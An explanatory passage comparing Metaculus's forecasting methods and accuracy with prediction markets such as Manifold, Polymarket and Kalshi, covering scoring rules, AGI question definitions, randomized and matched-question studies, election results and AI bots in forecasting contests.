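Metaculus forecasters don't tie up any money, so someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance can enter 10% whether the question takes five weeks or fifty years. But forecasters are scored only when a question resolves, so someone who forecasts on a 2050 question will wait decades for a score, and could earn points much sooner on questions about next month.

Old forecasts are another problem. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of a question's lifetime, so a forecast on a 20-year question can stand for two years, which is a long time in AI. Giving recent forecasts more weight doesn't fully solve this, because the weight depends on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody has updated for a year, the newest forecast still counts the most.

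Neither system can reward a correct forecast that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a YES share or receive a score. A forecaster on Metaculus can still enter an honest probability without paying anything, but a trader who buys YES and never sells gets nothing back whether or not extinction happens.

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that Metaculus can use its record of how each person did on recent questions to help with distant ones. It could ask the people who are most often right about the near future what they think about the far future. Alexander calls this imperfect but possibly "better than nothing". In a later FAQ there, Alexander wrote that forecasting tournaments do best on questions so distant that financial incentives have little effect.

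Alexander's argument depends on whether skill on short questions carries over to long ones. People often do well on short questions by following the news closely and knowing how often similar events happen. Forecasting AI in 2045 may depend more on having the right theory of what drives progress, and a good record on short questions is little evidence of that. The Community Prediction doesn't apply Alexander's idea anyway, because it doesn't use track records.

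### What counts as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. A forecast of when it will arrive depends heavily on the exact definition. Astral Codex Ten quotes the criteria of one Metaculus question, which required a single system able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine
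- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari, given only human-readable instructions
- answer exam questions across many fields, with at least 75% accuracy in every subject and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try

The question resolves on the date the last of these requirements is met, so the hardest one largely determines the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by a certain year AI has a 90% chance of meeting the exam and programming standards, a 70% chance of passing the Turing test and a 30% chance of building the car. That forecaster can give the whole question at most a 30% chance of resolving by then. The same person could give 70% to a contract that required only the Turing test, so the two forecasts would be at least 40 points apart without any disagreement about AI.

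Manifold often leaves the definition to a person. Scott Alexander gives the example of a market on whether, by 2050, there will be an AI that he considers human-level. A system that is plainly as capable as a person can then count as human-level even if it can't build a model car. But traders have to predict Alexander's judgement and honesty as well as the technology.

Metaculus and prediction markets also tend to ask about AGI in different ways. Metaculus often asks when AGI will arrive and publishes a median date, by which the crowd thinks arrival is as likely as not. A market contract usually asks whether AGI will arrive before a fixed date. To compare them, a reader needs the probability that Metaculus forecasters give to arrival by the contract's deadline. Even if both define AGI the same way, a 10% forecast on Metaculus and a price of 25 cents on a five-year contract that pays no interest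 could reflect the same belief, because nobody who believes the probability is 10% would trade at that price.

Detailed criteria can also go wrong over a long period. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten found an old contract on Foresight Exchange, a market founded in 1996, on whether the US government would collapse by 2025. It stood at 20% in 2021. Alexander guessed that this was because one of the listed signs of collapse was a dollar so devalued that gold cost $2,500 an ounce. Gold passed that price in 2024, but the government had not collapsed.

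### Who decides the outcome

Only administrators can resolve a Metaculus question, so they decide whether an AI system meets criteria like these. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain too unclear, and annul it if events overturn one of its key assumptions. Metaculus scores neither kind of question, so forecasters lose only the work they put in. The AGI question above also allowed for a vote by a committee of its author and two AI experts.

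Polymarket settles its markets through an outside system called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody disputes it in time. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it. Kalshi settles its own contracts and has a committee for disputed outcomes. On Manifold, the person who created the market normally decides the outcome.

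Doubts about whether a contract will pay out correctly can also distort its price. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a trader who corrects a price that is wrong by 10% should expect to lose money if the platform has a 15% chance of going bankrupt, stealing the money or resolving the contract incorrectly. The risk of bankruptcy grows with the length of the contract, and a vague term like AGI makes a wrong resolution more likely.

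### How Metaculus has done on AI

In 2023, Metaculus examined all of its resolved questions about AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. A critic had put the score at 0.237, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 50%, and called the forecasts "near chance". Metaculus replied that the critic's figure covered only a small subset of the questions.

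Metaculus also argued that even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a low score when questions are hard. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction's probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good answer to the charge that the forecasts were badly calibrated, but it doesn't show that they were very informative. Someone who knew only that each event had a 29% chance would expect to score about 0.206.

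Always saying 50% is also an easy forecast to beat. On Manifold, 32% of AI markets resolved YES. If the same share of Metaculus's 64 questions resolved YES, a person who answered 32% every time would have scored 0.217, nearly as good as the crowd's score.

The results were better on 88 questions that asked for a number or date. Metaculus scored each one as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the answer would fall below a given value, then averaged the Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range. Luck is very unlikely to explain that difference, but the even spread is a weak baseline because few people would think every value in the range equally likely.

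The analysis also bears on Alexander's argument for using track records. The Metaculus Prediction, a since-retired model that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, scored 0.182 on the yes-or-no questions, clearly better than the Community Prediction. On the number and date questions it did slightly worse, at 0.103. The model also pushed forecasts toward the extremes, which one of the analysts said had made some overconfident forecasts worse. The mixed result therefore doesn't settle whether weighting by skill helps on AI questions.

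All of these questions had resolved by 2023, so none tested a forecast made decades ahead. They also covered subjects as different as chip exports, funding and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question, including when AGI will arrive.

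## Which method has been more accurate

Some events are much easier to predict than others, so two platforms can be compared fairly only on the same questions with the same resolution rules. The forecasts should also come from the same times, since a price from the day before an election will usually be more accurate than a forecast from the summer. The forecasters should be comparable too, because a platform that attracts better forecasters may be more accurate even if its method is worse.

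### Randomized experiments

The Good Judgment Project came close to meeting these conditions. It competed in a forecasting tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and could assign volunteers to a method at random. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) covers two seasons in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events. Some participants traded through an order book and competed on earnings, while the rest stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

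In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But the teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than market prices once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. Each team had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac.

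The prediction polls' win over the markets didn't depend on the project's best forecasters. The researchers moved these "superforecasters", roughly the top 2%, into a separate group at the end of each season, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, went a step further and got both kinds of forecast from the same people. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions. Before each order went through, the trader had to state how likely the event was. Dana and colleagues used a Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale, their results were:

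| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| The same, then pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Average of the last line and the market price | 0.105 |

With the track-record weights, the best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst. The last adjustment, called extremizing, turned a combined forecast of 70% into 84%. Extremizing makes sense because people hold different evidence. If several of them each say 70% for separate reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them.

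The fully adjusted beliefs scored better than the price, but the difference could have been luck (p = 0.15). The average of beliefs and price beat the price alone more consistently (p = 0.004), scoring better on 85% of the questions. So the traders knew things that their trades had not put into the price.

However, traders could see the current price and the outstanding offers when they stated their beliefs, so a poll without a market beside it might have been less accurate. The traders also had no money at stake, since anyone who took part in at least 25 questions got the same $250 gift card.

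Timing mattered here too. In the first half of each question's life, the adjusted beliefs were more accurate, scoring 0.116 against 0.136 for prices. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.093 against 0.096. Most of the early gap came from discrimination, meaning that the beliefs were better at telling which events would happen. Traders' reluctance to tie up funds probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because it should mainly hurt calibration. Questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so these results are weak evidence about a five-year contract.

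Neither experiment shows that Metaculus would beat a market. The Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts but doesn't account for track records, and Metaculus doesn't extremize it. Its closest equivalent in the table is the 0.125 for recent beliefs, which is worse than the market price. The comparison is loose because Metaculus takes a median and has a different crowd, but the polls beat the market only when forecasts were weighted by skill.

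*Predicting replicability* compared prediction markets with the simple average of survey answers on whether 103 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The markets were right about 75 findings and the surveys about 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Matched questions on live platforms

People aren't randomly assigned to Metaculus or Manifold, but researchers can compare the two sites on the same questions. In *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets* (2023), a Metaculus employee compared them on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the same periods, the average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus's Community Prediction and 0.107 for Manifold's price. Metaculus was more accurate on 48 of the 64 questions.

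Metaculus clearly did better on these questions, but its method may not be the only reason. It had far more forecasters on them, and all of the questions had first interested Metaculus users. Many concerned the war in Ukraine, so they weren't 64 independent tests. The result also reflects badly on Manifold's traders, who could have profited by copying Metaculus's public forecasts.

Brier.fyi is a newer and broader comparison. In *Calibration City*, its maker, wasabipesto, reported linking 931 markets across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus after checking that the linked markets had essentially the same question. Kalshi had the best overall score, but only by a few percent, and its lead could change as the site adds questions. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on science.

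Two other matched tests come from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the research project. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the results. Its panel is selected, whereas anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so a win for the panel doesn't show that Metaculus would have won.

The first test, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks, using every day for which both had a forecast. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. Averaging within each meeting first, so that long-running questions don't count for more, gives 0.102 and 0.126. Each question had three possible outcomes, so these scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions. The evidence is weaker than the number of days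 suggests, because there were only 25 decisions and whoever leaned the right way on one of them got good scores for weeks.

The second test used forecasts from the day before the November 2026 election for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Good Judgment calculated these scores assuming that Mary Peltola would win Alaska, which was still too close to call. The Associated Press declared her the winner on 17 November (Lars Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, Newsweek, 2026), so the scores did not need to change.

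About 40% of the gap comes from Iowa. The superforecasters gave the Democrat there a 52% chance, Polymarket's price was 43%, and the Democrat won. Most of the rest comes from Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, where the superforecasters also gave the winning Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did. Polymarket was closer in Alaska, Maine and Nebraska. Senate races tend to swing together, so a panel that leaned slightly more Democratic than the market would beat it in many states in a good year for Democrats. The same panel might have lost by a similar margin in a good year for Republicans.

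### A million forecasts

The million-question study that Tabarrok described, which *PNAS* published in October 2026, doesn't match questions across platforms. According to its abstract, the forecasts were "overall highly calibrated" but had systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Hebrew-language article *Prediction Markets* that, across 1,014,122 forecasts, the probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

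Deadlines may explain some of the high probabilities. Dana and colleagues found the same tendency early in their questions and suggested that it arises because bets on an event happening can pay out before the deadline.

An earlier version of the *PNAS* study, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is rightly more cautious, since even Decker's forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated.

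For the same reason, good calibration doesn't show which platform is better. Brier scores don't either, if the questions differ. Suppose a market divides tomorrow's high temperature into ten ranges and lists each as a separate yes-or-no contract. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can give every range 10%. One contract resolves YES and nine resolve NO, so this person's Brier score is 0.09. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on AI questions, which is worse, but that doesn't make it a worse forecaster than the person guessing temperatures.

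Companies' own accuracy reports often compare platforms that forecast different events. Hypermind runs a prediction market without real-money bets, and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, found an average calibration error of under one percentage point over 1,141 markets. This is good evidence that a market can be well calibrated without real stakes, but weaker evidence that Hypermind is as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi, because the three platforms were not forecasting the same events.

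Decker deals with the problem by scoring market prices against other forecasts of the same events, including those from ViEWS, an Uppsala University model that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. The market prices were consistently more accurate than all of these except sports-betting odds, which are themselves market prices.

Decker also used traders' lucky wins to test whether more money makes prices more accurate. Polymarket traders who win a bet tend to spend the winnings in the kinds of markets where they already trade, so an election result can send extra money into, say, basketball contracts. Decker used these windfalls because people may prefer to bet on unusually easy or hard questions, which would skew a simple comparison of large and small markets. The extra money had no effect on accuracy in the short run. Decker doesn't rule out a slower effect, in which people build better forecasting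 models because they expect a large market.

### Elections and epidemics

Market calibration also varies with the topic and the time left before resolution, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket.

US elections are the markets' best-known success. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared markets with poll-based models in 2024, using trading data that Kalshi supplied. In the presidential race, the four markets without a tight limit on bets had average daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

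That result is less decisive than it looks because it comes from a single event. A market that gives Donald Trump a 58% chance every day scores 0.176 if he wins and 0.336 if he loses, while a model that stays at 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a few swing states had gone the other way, the models would have scored better than the market with the same forecasts. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so those results add less evidence than their number suggests. Kalshi's better scores in 19 Senate races are somewhat stronger evidence.

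Kalshi did worse in the House. It opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on these districts and Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than always forecasting 50%. This seems to conflict with Decker's finding that extra money doesn't help, but Decker studied money flowing into markets that people were already trading, which may differ from six-day-old contracts with almost no traders.

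The results of the 2026 midterms were less favorable to the markets. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis, which found that markets did no better than election models for most of the race but did better near the end, when the polls and models were out of date. Good Judgment took Polymarket's Senate prices from the day before the election, when the market should have done relatively well.

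A reader who prefers models still has to choose one in advance. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, listed the final odds of a Democratic Senate majority. Silver Bulletin gave 82%, Morris's own FiftyPlusOne 79%, and The Economist about 50%. Polymarket and Kalshi were both at about 76%. Democrats won the majority, but the markets would have been a reasonable choice for someone who couldn't tell beforehand which model to trust.

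Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that researchers doubt markets forecast infectious disease well. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. It later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. Traders may have overreacted to alarming news, but 19% could also have been a reasonable forecast that they were right to lower once the outbreak was contained. This example and Kalshi's badly wrong forecast of German COVID-19 cases are reasons for caution about disease markets, though two examples can't establish how accurate those markets are in general.

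### AI forecasters

These comparisons all involve mostly human crowds, but the makeup of such crowds is changing quickly. The summer 2026 Metaculus Cup was open to people and bots, and on 20 August a bot led and AI held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished first and second in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026), and no AI had won the cup before.

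Metaculus also runs a regular contest between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot.

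A team of all 274 bots did far worse, finishing 12 points behind the professionals. Adding forecasters doesn't help if most of them are much weaker than those already there. The Good Judgment Project's researchers dealt with the same problem by weighting people by their records.

Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction by default, so an AI's forecast affects it only if people read it and change their own forecasts. On a market, anyone can have a program trade, and its trades move the price directly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a start-up founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

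Alexander believes these founders, but their stories are weak evidence about AI traders in general. Founders whose programs lost money have less reason to talk about it. A program can also profit by reacting to news faster than people do, or by exploiting price gaps between platforms, without being better at predicting what will happen next month.

An AI system can also forecast well by copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that an AI system the Financial Times tested on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions only matched the market. According to its written explanation, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 forecast. A forecast based mostly on market prices will be about as accurate as they are, and trading on it would do little to make those prices more accurate.
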